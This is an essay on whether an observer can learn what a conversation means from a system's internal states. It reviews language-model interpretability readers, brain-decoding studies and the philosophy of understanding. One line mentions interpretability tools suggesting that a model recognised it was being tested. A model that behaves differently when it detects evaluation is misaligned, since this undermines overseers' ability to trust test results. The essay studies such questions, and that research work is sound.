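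In 2024, Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt published LatentQA, for which they trained a decoder to answer questions about recorded states. They gave it states paired with questions and correct answers, much as others train models to answer questions about pictures. In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained readers they called activation oracles on a wider range of tasks. If such a reader were reliable, an observer could ask it whether the traveller had missed the train, and its answers would come close to Chalmers's thought log.

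Gurnee and colleagues warn that methods that produce whole sentences carry a greater risk of descriptions that have no basis in the states. A language model used as the reader can predict how conversations at stations usually go. If it picked up only "train" and "question" from the states, it could still produce "The traveller is asking whether the train has left", and that sentence would look just as convincing as one drawn entirely from the states.

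In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li and colleagues (2025) found that methods for describing a model's internal states in words could succeed on earlier researchers' tests without any access to those states. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected the knowledge of the model that wrote them rather than that of the model being read. A high score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that a reader has found anything in the states, just as a plausible picture decoded from a brain scan is weak evidence until someone has tried the decoder on noise.

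States usually contain a good deal of the text that produced them, so a reader might recover the words "Onko juna jo lähtenyt?" from the states and then explain them from its own knowledge of Finnish. That would be a failure for somebody studying how the system works. The observer, who mainly wants to know what the conversation is about, would still learn that the traveller had asked whether the train had left. But the observer could have got the same help by giving the reader the transcript.

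Natural-language autoencoders seem to offer a better check, because the text has to contain enough information to rebuild the state. But successful rebuilding doesn't show that the words have their ordinary meanings. Suppose the program that writes the text always uses "cow" for trains and "train" for cows, and the program that reads it always reverses the swap. The rebuilt states would be the same as without the swap, but an observer who read the text would expect a cow at platform 2. This is a practical version of Putnam's shuffle. Such a swap is less likely if both programs start out as ordinary language models, which already use "cow" for cows, but a good rebuilding score can't rule it out.

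Nanda thinks that when the Jacobian lens and natural-language autoencoders both suggest that a model has recognised that it is being tested, each result gives some support to the other. But both methods rely on the way the model represents words, so they could make the same mistakes.

A stronger check is to look for information that is in the system's working state but not in the text. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles could recover facts that researchers had trained into a model but that were absent from the text it was processing. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens on a simpler case. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, so someone reading only the request could not tell which sport it would name. Just before the model answered "Soccer", that word was prominent among the lens's labels. When the researchers swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the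 states, the model answered "Rugby".

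## What readers of brain activity recover

Researchers can record every number in a language model and rerun it with some of them changed, which nobody can do with a brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual scanning method, measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag several seconds behind nerve cell activity. It divides the brain into blocks called voxels, typically more than two millimetres across, each containing a huge number of cells. Even so, researchers have used these scans to tell what people were holding in mind when they had nothing to look at.

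### A remembered tilt

In *Decoding reveals the contents of visual working memory in early visual areas*, Harrison and Tong (2009) showed people two gratings (striped patterns) one after the other, tilted in different directions. A cue then indicated which one to remember, and people held it in mind for several seconds until a test grating appeared. They had seen both gratings on every trial, so any difference in brain activity during the wait should reflect which one they were remembering.

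Researchers usually read such scans with a linear classifier, a program that multiplies the signal from each voxel by a weight and adds up the results. The program might output "left" if the total is above zero and "right" if it is below. With two voxels weighted 2 and −1, signals of 3 and 4 give a total of 2, so the output is "left", while signals of 1 and 4 give −2, so it is "right". The program learns the weights from trials labeled with the correct answer, and researchers test it on the remaining trials.

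Harrison and Tong could tell which grating a person was remembering more than 80 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Seeing is remembering* (Bownds, 2009) reports that this held even for participants whose overall activity had fallen to baseline during the wait. The information was therefore in the pattern of activity across the voxels, not in the amount of activity.

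In a second experiment, people looked at gratings that had nothing to do with their task. The British Psychological Society reports that the resulting patterns of brain activity closely matched those from the memory experiment. An observer who had learned which pattern goes with seeing a left tilt could therefore recognise a left tilt held in memory after the grating has gone.

The program can only output one of two answers, though, and the researchers chose both. It would still output "left" or "right" if a participant spent the wait thinking about lunch.

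### Memories that leave little activity

Some studies have found no sustained activity while people were remembering something. In *‘Activity-silent’ working memory in prefrontal cortex*, Mark Stokes describes how the brain might hold such a memory in temporary changes to the connections between cells. The cells could then stay quiet until something activated them, and their response would depend on what the person was remembering.

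Michael Wolff and others tested this idea in 2017 by showing people a bright image during the wait. The image was always the same and irrelevant to the task. They recorded the response with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They could read items from this response that they couldn't find in the EEG before the image appeared. *Maintenance of color memoranda in activity-quiescent working memory states* reports their comparison with sonar, where a different echo from the same pulse means that something different is below. It also suggests the more cautious name "activity-quiescent", which seems wise because electrodes on the scalp miss much of the brain's activity.

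A display of activity alone could therefore leave out part of what a person has in working memory. A traveller might remember his platform number throughout an announcement about something else, while the display showed no trace of the number until the guard asked where he was going. The observer couldn't conclude from the missing trace that he had forgotten it. The observer also can't send a pulse. Each new word in the conversation might have a similar effect, because it changes the activity in the listener's brain. But the words keep changing, so it would be hard to tell how much of each response came from the word and how much from the memory.

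The observer may also need more than one code for the same memory. *Revealing hidden states in visual working memory using electroencephalography* found the remembered tilt both in the brain's response to the original grating and in its response to a later pulse, but the two patterns had nothing detectable in common, so learning to read the first would not have helped an observer read the second. Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2020), in *Drifting codes within a stable coding scheme for working memory*, report a less discouraging result. The brain's response to a pulse changed during the wait, but the way it distinguished the tilts stayed the same.

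### The gist of a story

Understanding a conversation requires recovering much more than the tilt of a grating. Tang, LeBel and colleagues tried to recover whole stories from fMRI scans of people listening to them in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (2023). Each participant first spent 16 hours in the scanner listening to podcasts, according to Mesa's *What Can ChatGPT-like Language Models Tell Us About the Brain?*

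The researchers used these hours to build a model that predicts how a given participant's brain will respond to any string of words. To decode a new story, they had a language model propose several continuations of the text. They predicted the brain's response to each, kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan, and repeated the process for the next few words. The language model is necessary because people hear several words a second, and the slow blood signal blurs them together. It proposes only plausible English, so there are far fewer options to compare with the scan.

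One of the test stories is about a woman who jumps out of a car to escape an angry man. She then meets a stranger in the street, and they become friends over a packet of cigarettes. Tang and colleagues print the text that they decoded from three listeners:

| In the story | First listener | Second listener | Third listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is crying and has no shoes or wallet | A woman is stressed and anxious | Somebody talks about friends and a girlfriend | "i was crying i didn't have my purse" |
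| The stranger asks for a cigarette | Somebody offers a beer | Somebody asks for money | Somebody asks for money |
| She has no driving licence | "i had to get my license to drive" | Somebody phones a friend for a lift | "she has not even started to learn to drive yet" |

A reader of these texts would learn that the story involved a frightened or crying woman and something to do with driving. They would also learn that one person asked another for something, but would be wrong about what it was. None of the three texts mentions a cigarette in the first six and a half minutes. All three give many details without any sign of doubt. The first listener's text, for example, describes a woman in a black suit, but the stranger in the story is wearing cut-off shorts and a vest. A reader could not tell from the texts which words the scan supports and which the language model added to complete a sentence.

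The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, the number of words that someone would have to change, add or remove to recover the original, divided by the number of words in the original. In notes on an earlier version of the paper, Matuschak gives rates of 0.92 to 0.94, but points out that these high figures are misleading when the aim is to capture the gist. If the original is "The train is late", the paraphrase "Our train was delayed" has an error rate of 0.75, while "The train isn't late", which means the opposite, has a rate of 0.25.

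A better measure for the observer is what somebody can learn from the decoded text. Tang and colleagues gave it to people who hadn't heard the story, and these readers could answer just over half of 16 comprehension questions. They understood some of the story from text decoded from somebody else's brain activity, but they already knew English and a good deal about people.

The language model didn't produce the decoder's results alone, because they depended on whose brain was scanned. Nature Asia reports that a decoder trained on one participant performed poorly on another. It also reports that when two stories played at once, the decoder recovered the one the participant was following. Scimex's *Mind-reading device can tell the story you're imagining* adds that it could recover the meaning of silent films and of stories that people only imagined. So the decoder reads something closer to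 what a person has in mind than to what they hear.

For the same reason, it needs the person's cooperation. Training it requires the person to listen willingly for hours. Even after training, participants could spoil the results by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. An observer of an unwilling speaker might therefore get fluent text that is unrelated to the conversation.

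### Captions for things seen and remembered

In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) decoded descriptions of short videos from brain scans of six people, taken while they watched the videos and while they recalled them. Other people had written 20 captions for each video. A language model turned the captions into lists of numbers, and Horikawa trained a linear decoder to predict those numbers from the scans.

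To describe a new video, the method starts with a placeholder that has no meaning. A second language model suggests words to add or replace, and the method keeps the versions whose numbers come closest to those decoded from the scan. After a hundred rounds the result is usually a readable sentence. From these sentences Horikawa could pick the right video out of a hundred about half the time, where chance would be 1 per cent. For recalled videos, the best participants reached nearly 40 per cent. (Most of these results come from averaging several scans of the same video or memory, which nobody could do with a remark made once on a platform.)

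The results were almost as good when Horikawa left out the brain areas that specialise in language. The participants were native Japanese speakers, but the decoder produced English sentences because the captions were in English. An observer who knew no Japanese could therefore read what a Japanese speaker had seen. But the interpretation came from the people who had watched the videos and written the captions, and the decoder extended it to new scans.

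A list of words would have been enough to identify many of the videos, so Horikawa also tested whether the word order came from the scan. Shuffling all the words, or only the nouns, made the sentences match the human captions less well. The shuffled sentences also matched the numbers decoded from the scan less well, but this is limited evidence because the method had picked each original sentence for matching those numbers. Stronger evidence comes from decoders trained on captions with shuffled words. These produced jumbled sentences that still contained suitable words, so the second language model wasn't simply turning everything into good English.

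Horikawa admits that the decoder might still be relying on what usually happens in videos, and he can't say whether it would decode "a man bites a dog" correctly. An observer with only a Finnish word list would read "Miestä puri koira" ("a dog bit the man") as "man bit dog". A decoder might make the opposite mistake and report that the dog bit the man because dogs generally do. Horikawa describes the output as a translation that passes through a particular framework, not a pure readout of the brain.

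### Inner speech

Many people also talk to themselves silently. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues studied this in four people who had lost much or all of their ability to speak through motor neurone disease or a stroke (*Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, 2025). Surgeons had implanted tiny electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement, including the movements of speech. Such electrodes record brain activity in far more detail than a scanner does.

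The researchers found that imagining saying a word produces a weaker version of the brain activity pattern produced by trying to say it. Three participants then imagined saying whole sentences while a decoder displayed the decoded words on a screen. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the error rates were 14, 24 and 33 per cent. With 125,000 words, which two of the participants tried, they ranged from 26 to 54 per cent.

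The participants were following instructions to imagine those sentences. To look for inner speech that nobody had asked for, the researchers had one participant memorise three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then move a joystick in those directions. They could decode each direction from the speech area at better than chance while the participant waited to move. They couldn't do so when the participant had only one arrow to remember, even though the hand movement was the same, or when the participant had to remember the directions as a drawing. The signal was also stronger when they told the participant to memorise the arrows in words than when they told the participant to use pictures. The decoder was evidently picking up the words "up, right, up" as the participant rehearsed them, as most people do with a telephone number.

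In another test, two participants counted coloured shapes in a grid, and the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on. A language model could easily have produced this rise by itself, since "three" usually follows "two", so Kunz and colleagues used one that ignored the neighbouring words when choosing each number. The rise must therefore have come from the recording. They found no such trend when the participants imagined ordinary sentences.

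Free thought was much harder to decode. When Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think of a favourite film quotation, the decoder produced more words than when they asked them to clear their minds, but most of the output was gibberish. The researchers chose not to publish the few plausible phrases because they couldn't tell whether these reflected what anybody had been thinking. An observer of a system's working memory would have the same difficulty if they had nothing to check a plausible reading against.

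Decoders of this kind recover speech sounds, which a language model then assembles into words. If a Finnish traveller silently said "juna on myöhässä", the display would show those words in Finnish, and the observer would still need to interpret them. Decoders like Horikawa's instead produce a description in the language of the captions, but that description already includes somebody else's interpretation.

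### Sentences from noise

Implants require surgery and scanners are very large, so researchers want to get text from EEG, which needs only a cap. Several groups reported systems that did this. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested one of these designs with three language models, using recordings from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They also trained and tested the same systems on random numbers in place of the recordings.

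They paid particular attention to a practice called teacher-forcing. A system normally chooses each word on the basis of the words it has already produced. With teacher-forcing, it gets the correct previous words instead, even if its own guesses were wrong. Somebody who has just been told "The train is running ten minutes" doesn't need to read minds to guess "late". The scores below show roughly what percentage of the words that a system produced were also in the correct sentence:

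| Language model | Correct previous words supplied? | EEG | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Yes | 39.3 | 39.7 |
| BART | No | 13.7 | 14.2 |
| Pegasus | Yes | 38.2 | 39.2 |
| Pegasus | No | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| T5 | Yes | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| T5 | No | 16.6 | 15.5 |

The systems scored slightly higher with noise than with EEG in most rows of the table. They also scored about the same when Jo and colleagues trained them on EEG and tested them on noise, or the reverse. When one system wasn't given the correct words, its output for a lukewarm film review was "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." Someone who saw only that sentence would learn nothing about what the participant was reading and would have no reason to doubt it.

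This result counts against those systems, but EEG may still contain information about words. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) tried the smaller task of identifying single words. Using recordings from 723 people, their method outperformed existing ones and decoded some words that were absent from the training set. EEG was harder to decode than magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields with much bulkier equipment.

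It remains doubtful that whole sentences can be recovered from EEG. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) finds that several leading systems still depend on teacher-forcing and produce nothing useful without it. *Brain-CLIPLM* (2026) proposes recovering only a few key words from the EEG and having a language model build a sentence around them. Key words may well be the most that can be recovered from the signal. They give little more than the topic, so a reader would do better to rely on them than on the generated sentence.

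The same objection doesn't apply to the other decoders, because their results depended on brain activity. One picked the right video out of a hundred more often than the 1% expected by chance, and Tang's worked less well on people it hadn't been trained on.

### What the decoder uses and what the brain uses

Even a decoder that relies on the recording may not be reading what the brain represents. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticise the assumption that decoding information from a pattern of brain activity gives strong evidence about what the pattern represents. They call this assumption the decoder's dictum. They define a representation as a state that carries information and plays a part in the system because of that information.

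The case for the dictum rests on linear classifiers, which add up weighted signals. A nerve cell can do the same with signals from other cells, so if a linear classifier can extract some information, the rest of the brain presumably could too. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a classifier uses any difference that separates the researchers' conditions, whether or not the brain uses it.

The main example is the tilt of a grating. Cells in the first visual area of the brain respond to tilt, but cells that prefer the same tilt are in columns narrower than a voxel, so a scanner shouldn't be able to tell them apart. Nobody is sure why tilt can still be decoded from this area. One suggestion is that the classifier detects the edges of the grating, which are partly a by-product of how the researchers drew it.

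Better decoding doesn't show where the brain represents something. In one study, researchers could decode visual motion with 86 per cent accuracy from the first visual area, but only 65 per cent from an area that specialises in motion. Decoding can also fail in areas that do represent the information. In monkeys, researchers couldn't decode the identity of a face from scans of areas whose individual cells clearly distinguish one face from another.

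Defenders of decoding can reply that some of the information affects what people do. In one experiment, researchers could decode a shape's category from two parts of the visual system, but in one of them only when the participant answered correctly, which suggests that the participant was using the information there. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as evidence but don't think it is enough, because a region may carry information that only correlates with what the brain uses. They would prefer evidence that the structure of the activity predicts behaviour in detail. For example, people take longer to classify an object when its activity pattern lies closer to the classifier's dividing line.

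Duan and Curtis (2024), in *Visual working memories are abstractions of percepts*, tested the suspicion about edges directly, using gratings that had the same tilt but opposite edge effects. People's remembered tilts didn't depend on which kind of grating they had seen, so in this case the decoder seems to have been reading the tilt. But *Working memory signals in early visual cortex are present in weak and strong imagers* acknowledges that decoding studies generally can't rule out every alternative, such as where people direct their attention or what movement they are preparing.

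Whether a signal represents a belief or only accompanies it often matters less to the observer than to a neuroscientist. If a traveller always taps his foot when he believes that the train is late, the observer can infer his belief from the tapping, even though the tapping doesn't represent anything. The difference becomes important when the traveller is mistaken. Suppose a decoder was trained on travellers who understood the announcements, but it actually tracks the sound of the words. It would still output "the train is late" for a man who misheard and thinks the train has been cancelled, and the observer wouldn't understand why he left the station.

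## Tests that would show that the observer understands

If an observer could say why the traveller who misheard the announcement left the station, they would have done better than the decoder. But one good answer might be luck, and nobody could say what it was evidence of without deciding what "understand" means. In a review of essays on the Chinese room, Rapaport reports Terry Winograd's view that the question of whether a computer understands language has no answer because the word has too many senses. Rapaport replies that people can choose one sense and then judge humans and computers by the same criteria. For example, understanding a newspaper editorial can mean being able to answer ordinary comprehension questions about it, or it can mean catching its political undertones.

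The observer's understanding is also a matter of degree, so no single test is enough. The tests below go roughly from the weakest evidence to the strongest, though the order is debatable.

### From naming the topic to joining in

Naming the topic shows only the lowest level of understanding, because an observer can often do it by spotting a few words that look familiar, such as "Helsinki" or "taksi". Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that does something similar in English by searching for key words. If somebody types "My father is afraid of everybody," it picks out "father" and responds with "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The reply is on topic, but the program could give the same one if everybody were afraid of the father.

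Questions about what was said are a better test, because the observer has to know whether the train has left, not only that somebody mentioned a train. But people can often guess the answers. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* reports that undergraduates scored well above chance on the reading questions of an American college entrance exam without seeing the passages. Lee, Godwin and Drieghe cite a similar result for another reading test, on which students got 44 to 47 per cent of the answers right without the passages, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. An observer who assumes that trains are usually late will do well on questions about late trains. The questions should therefore include some with unlikely answers, such as that the train left early.

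An observer who points to the thing the speakers mean shows a connection between Finnish and the world that written answers can't show. This tests only whether the observer knows which train the speakers meant, which is one part of knowing what was said. (If the train is late, the observer may have to wait until it pulls in to point to it.) A dog that runs to the front door when it hears "walk" would pass a simple version of this test, even if its owner had just said that there would be no walk today. Pointing also can't show whether the observer takes a word to mean rabbits or undetached rabbit parts. And an observer can fail the test while understanding the conversation, as a blind person might follow the complaint about the orange scarf but be unable to point to the scarf.

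Noticing a mistake or a joke usually requires knowing what the speaker meant, but sometimes surface clues are enough. If the system says that a train will leave at 11.10 and reach Helsinki at 11.00, somebody who knew no Finnish could spot the mistake from the digits. Jokes are often followed by "hahaha", and an observer who kept counts of words could pick out odd remarks because their words rarely occur together. Explaining the joke or correcting the mistake would be more convincing. The testers could also mix in some remarks that are strange but true, such as that a reindeer is holding up the train.

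Predicting the effect of changing a state mainly tests whether the observer understands how the system works. If state 5120 usually precedes "bussi" in the record, the observer can predict that putting 5120 in place of 4417 will produce "bussi", without knowing what the word means. The prediction tests understanding of the conversation when it is about something that has never happened in the record. An observer who thinks that 3308 means "late" and 7741 means "cancelled" might predict that, after a swap, the system will advise the traveller to take the bus. A wrong prediction isn't conclusive, since the observer may have the right meaning but be wrong about what the system uses the state for. For example, when researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's states, Claude went on writing in Spanish.

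Applying earlier learning to a new subject is stronger evidence that the observer knows what sentences mean. Suppose an observer who has studied only railway conversations moves on to a library, where somebody says, "Kirja on myöhässä." If the testers explain that "kirja" means "book", the observer should be able to work out that the book is overdue. A list of translated sentences would not help, because the observer needs rules for combining words. The observer could still pass by luck if library conversations followed the same pattern as railway ones, with a customer asking whether something has arrived and a clerk saying that it hasn't. So the testers should use familiar words in combinations that the record doesn't contain.

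The testers could switch off the display and have the observer join the conversation. This would test every grade of understanding at once, and the observer could no longer read the answers off the labels. The testers could let the observer reply by letter, so that nobody fails just for being slow.

A Finnish speaker would have to judge the replies. Rapaport thinks the native speaker's verdict should override the learner's own. Beginners in a second language labor to work out what was said and how to reply, and may not feel that they understand even when the native speaker can see that they do. That is reasonable for beginners, but native speakers are also easy to fool. Block recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to his program in private. Searle's man would also pass this test easily without knowing that the story is about a hamburger. So even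 the hardest test needs a check on where the answers came from.

### A worked experiment

The simplest test is to take away the information the observer is supposed to be learning from. For example, three teams of English speakers who know no Finnish could spend a month studying records of old Finnish conversations, then answer 40 multiple-choice questions in English about a new one, with four options each. Each team would agree on a single set of answers. One team would get only the transcripts. The second would also get the system's true states, shown as codes. The third would get the transcripts with states from other conversations, which look just as convincing.

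A team that only guessed would get 10 right on average. The chance of getting exactly *k* right is C(40, *k*) × 0.25ᵏ × 0.75⁴⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(40, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 40. Adding these chances from a team's score up to 40 gives the chance of doing at least that well by luck. The scores below are invented, but the chances follow from them:

| Team | Right out of 40 (invented) | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
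|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 12 | 28 per cent |
| Transcript with true states | 27 | About 1 in 53 million |
| Transcript with states from another conversation | 11 | 42 per cent |

Guessers often score 11 or 12, so those scores need no explanation. A score of 27 does, but comparing it with guessing can't show that the team got it by using the states. The team might have done just as well from the transcripts alone, as the students did on the reading questions without the passages. That is why the test needs a transcript-only team. Its score of 12 suggests that the Finnish text, the familiar names and a general knowledge of stations don't help much.

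Giving one team the wrong states tests whether any display would help, for instance because people might work harder if they think they have inside information. That team scored 11, while the team with the true states scored 27. If those 38 correct answers had been distributed at random among the two teams' 80 answers, the team with the true states would have got 27 or more only about once in 3,000 times. So, if the teams were otherwise alike, the true states probably contained something about the conversation that helped people answer questions in English.

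The figure of 1 in 53 million overstates the strength of the result because it is correct only if each answer is a separate guess. A team that worked out what "juna" meant might get six questions right at once. There was also only one team for each display, so one gifted codebreaker could account for the difference. A real experiment would need several conversations and many teams randomly assigned to the displays.

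The team that scored 27 may have known only 23 of the answers, because guessing the other 17 would get it about four more by luck. A team that knew three answers and guessed the rest would average about 12, so the transcript-only team may have learnt a little Finnish without the test showing it.

The team with the true states might also have learnt to read the display but hardly any Finnish. To find out, the testers could have the team study with the true states and take the test with the wrong ones, as Jo and colleagues did with EEG and noise. If the team still scored about 27, it had learnt enough Finnish to do without the display. If its score fell to 11, it had been relying on the display and would have little chance of joining the conversation with it switched off.

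### Labels in the observer's own language

If the display had shown English labels such as "train, departure, late" instead of the codes the teams saw, people could have chosen "The train hasn't left yet" without looking at the Finnish, and a score of 27 might show only that they could read English. The experiment would need a fourth team that saw the labels but no transcript. If this team got 26 right, the transcript would have added almost nothing. If it got 17, the ten extra correct answers from the team that saw both would be some evidence that people had used the labels and the Finnish together, perhaps by working out from the Finnish whether the train had left late or hadn't left at all.

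English labels also complicate the comparison with the wrong states. Codes from another conversation are useless to a team, but a team that reads "cow, sale, cheap" might decide that the travellers were at a cattle market and reject answers it would otherwise have chosen. If the team with true labels scores higher than the team with false ones, the gap could therefore be partly due to the false labels misleading the second team. The testers can check this by comparing the misled team with the one that had only the transcript.

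Comparing these teams would not show where the information in the labels came from. Somebody who read Finnish could write excellent labels from the transcript without looking at the states. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied readers that answer in sentences, in a paper since retitled *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*. They found that a reader which had learnt facts about invented people would report those facts from the states of a model that had learnt nothing about those people. The test therefore needs another team, whose labels come from the transcript alone. If it does as well as the team whose labels come from the states, the labels have helped people follow the conversation, but there is no reason to credit the states.

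### Block's table of answers

Controls of this kind test what the states contributed. They don't answer a more general worry, that somebody could pass any test of behaviour by looking up the answers. Block asks us to imagine all the conversations that two people could type in an hour. There are finitely many of them, because there are finitely many strings that anyone could type in that time. A large and clever team goes through them and keeps those in which one party always replies sensibly. For consistency, it might choose the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. A simple machine can then hold a conversation as follows:

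1. A judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them.

The machine talks like this for an hour without saying anything foolish. Block thinks it still "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the team thought of every reply in advance. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

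Block's argument is about intelligence, but it applies to understanding at least as well. He mentions a person who knows only English and has memorised replies in Chinese. This person is intelligent but doesn't understand Chinese. Similarly, an observer who had memorised enough Finnish replies could join the conversation on the platform without understanding Finnish.

One objection is that nobody could build the table. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly. That seems right about definitions, but the tests here are meant as evidence about a particular observer, and evidence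 can be good even if it would mislead people in some imaginable world.

The argument is weaker still if the testers can watch the observer learn. They know how long the record is and what is in it, and they can read the notebook. An observer who replies sensibly, without help, to a sentence that isn't in the record can't simply have looked up the reply. The testers might also see the observer guess that "ei" means "no", test this on fifty exchanges, and cross out an earlier guess that it meant "yes". Block would presumably welcome such evidence. He says that if people ever build an intelligent machine, they will probably do so by giving it ways to learn and solve problems, and that its intelligence will then be its own.

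Two of his other examples are still a problem. He suggests that a fairly small store of conversations, together with tricks like Weizenbaum's, might do as well as most people, since people misread sentences, get bored and let their attention wander. An observer could also get by for some time on two hundred stock replies and a habit of asking questions back. Someone who had read the notebook would notice, but a Finn on the platform might not.

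In the other example, Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so in effect they play each other and his own ability makes no difference. An observer with English labels may be in much the same position, passing on what the labeller understood. A chatbot in the observer's place may be too, because it has probably read a great deal of Finnish in training. Testers who watched it study the record would find out little unless they also knew what it had learnt beforehand.

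*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to *Psychologism and behaviorism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, good enough questions might expose an observer who relied on stored replies, without anyone reading the notebook. The library test is an attempt at such questions. But it would be odd to rely on questions alone when we can also read the notebook.

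### Whether understanding is easier to establish from inside

Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt thought that seeing how a machine works was a great advantage. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *A Chinese Room that Understands* (2002) they accept that Searle refutes the claim that any program that passes the Turing test must understand. But they say he does not refute the claim that somebody could write a program that meets the ordinary criteria for understanding. They want a definition of "understand" that provides a test of whether anybody has written such a program. According to Rapaport, their tests are translating, answering questions and similar tasks.

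Simon and Eisenstadt don't consider passing those tests quite enough, because they say that understanding also involves using the right "intensions". A word's intension is roughly what somebody uses to decide which things the word applies to. For "train", it might include running on rails and carrying passengers. They discuss three programs and argue that people can see them using the right intensions, which the programs acquire by associating words with things detected through sensory input. Because people can inspect a program's workings, they conclude that it is easier to establish that a machine understands than that a person does.

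In an earlier paper, *Human and machine interpretation of expressions in formal systems*, Simon and Eisenstadt (1998) argue that a person needs a suitable semantics to recognise a proof as a proof of Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems. They found no difference between the processes that people and machines need for this.

They are right that looking inside can expose a cheat. They compare the Chinese room to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to tap out the answers to sums but was responding to his trainer's unconscious cues. They say that anybody who watched Searle's man closely would find him out too, though the encyclopedia entry criticises them for not explaining how. The method is clearer for the observer. Testers can remove the states, or swap them for those of another conversation, which is like hiding the trainer from the horse. If the observer is a machine,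 they can also delete what it has learnt about "myöhässä" and check whether the right answers disappear. They can't do this to a person, but they could remove a page from the notebook.

Finding the right intension inside a machine is much harder than ruling out a table of answers. The testers have to identify which of its states is its idea of a train, which is the same kind of problem the observer faced with 4417. They are better placed than the observer was, because they know Finnish and can try the machine on as many trains and ferries as they like, but they still have to interpret what they find. They can ask a human observer what a notebook entry means, so the machine isn't obviously easier to test.

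People may also draw opposite conclusions from the same workings. Searle agrees that anybody would credit a sufficiently humanlike robot with understanding, but only until they learned that it was a computer matching symbols by their shape. Simon and Eisenstadt think that knowing how the program works strengthens the case for understanding, while Searle thinks that it destroys the case. Rapaport thinks that each of the three programs covers only part of what understanding language involves, so they fall short of what Simon and Eisenstadt claim, but he counts them as progress.

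### What each view would accept as evidence against it

Searle wouldn't change his mind if a machine passed all these tests. In Scientific American (1990), he describes the Turing test as his opponents' test of success. Even when his answers are just like a native speaker's, he says, "I still understand nothing" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Critics ask how he knows that other people understand anything, if not by their behaviour. He replies that the problem is what he attributes to them when he says that they understand, not how he knows that they do.

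Human observers differ from other observers here because Searle's argument relies on what a person in the room would and wouldn't know. If somebody came out of the room and explained in English that the story was about a burnt hamburger, he could hardly deny that this person had understood it. Those who think that an observer can learn only a description of states should therefore weaken that claim if people who had only codes and links passed the library test, and the controls ruled out other sources of help. They wouldn't need to if the labels were in English. Harnad could accept even success with codes, since he allows that somebody who already has a language might decipher another. He would have to reconsider if a learner with no first language and no experience of the world came to understand Finnish from symbols alone, but it is hard to see how anyone could run that experiment.

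Followers of Davidson or Lewis should worry if one team after another had long records and a view of the platform and still scored no better than guessers. Failure with the record alone would trouble them less, because both philosophers gave their interpreters more than that. They should say in advance how much evidence is enough, or they could explain away every failure by asking for more. They may find it hard to name a figure, because the method for matching one model's code to another's without a key hardly worked until it had enough examples. A team that scored 11 after a month might likewise do far better after five months.

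No score on the 40 questions counts against Putnam or Burge, who never said that people couldn't find out whether a train had left. Externalists claim that identical inner states can be about different things. Giving observers the matching records from Tampere and Oulu and asking which is which couldn't refute that claim either, because if they did better than guessing, the most likely explanation would be that the records weren't quite identical. Experiments might show that real records nearly always contain enough clues to the surroundings. Externalism would then matter less to the observer, but it could still be true.

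If ten teams worked separately and all concluded that the conversation was about trains, anyone who doubts that the record can distinguish trains from ferries should reconsider. Quine wouldn't have to, because he could say that people with similar habits of thought will naturally choose the same translation, and that a translation in terms of train parts would have passed the same tests. If five of the teams concluded that the conversation was about ferries and answered the questions just as well, the doubt would look justified, at least until all ten teams had visited the platform.
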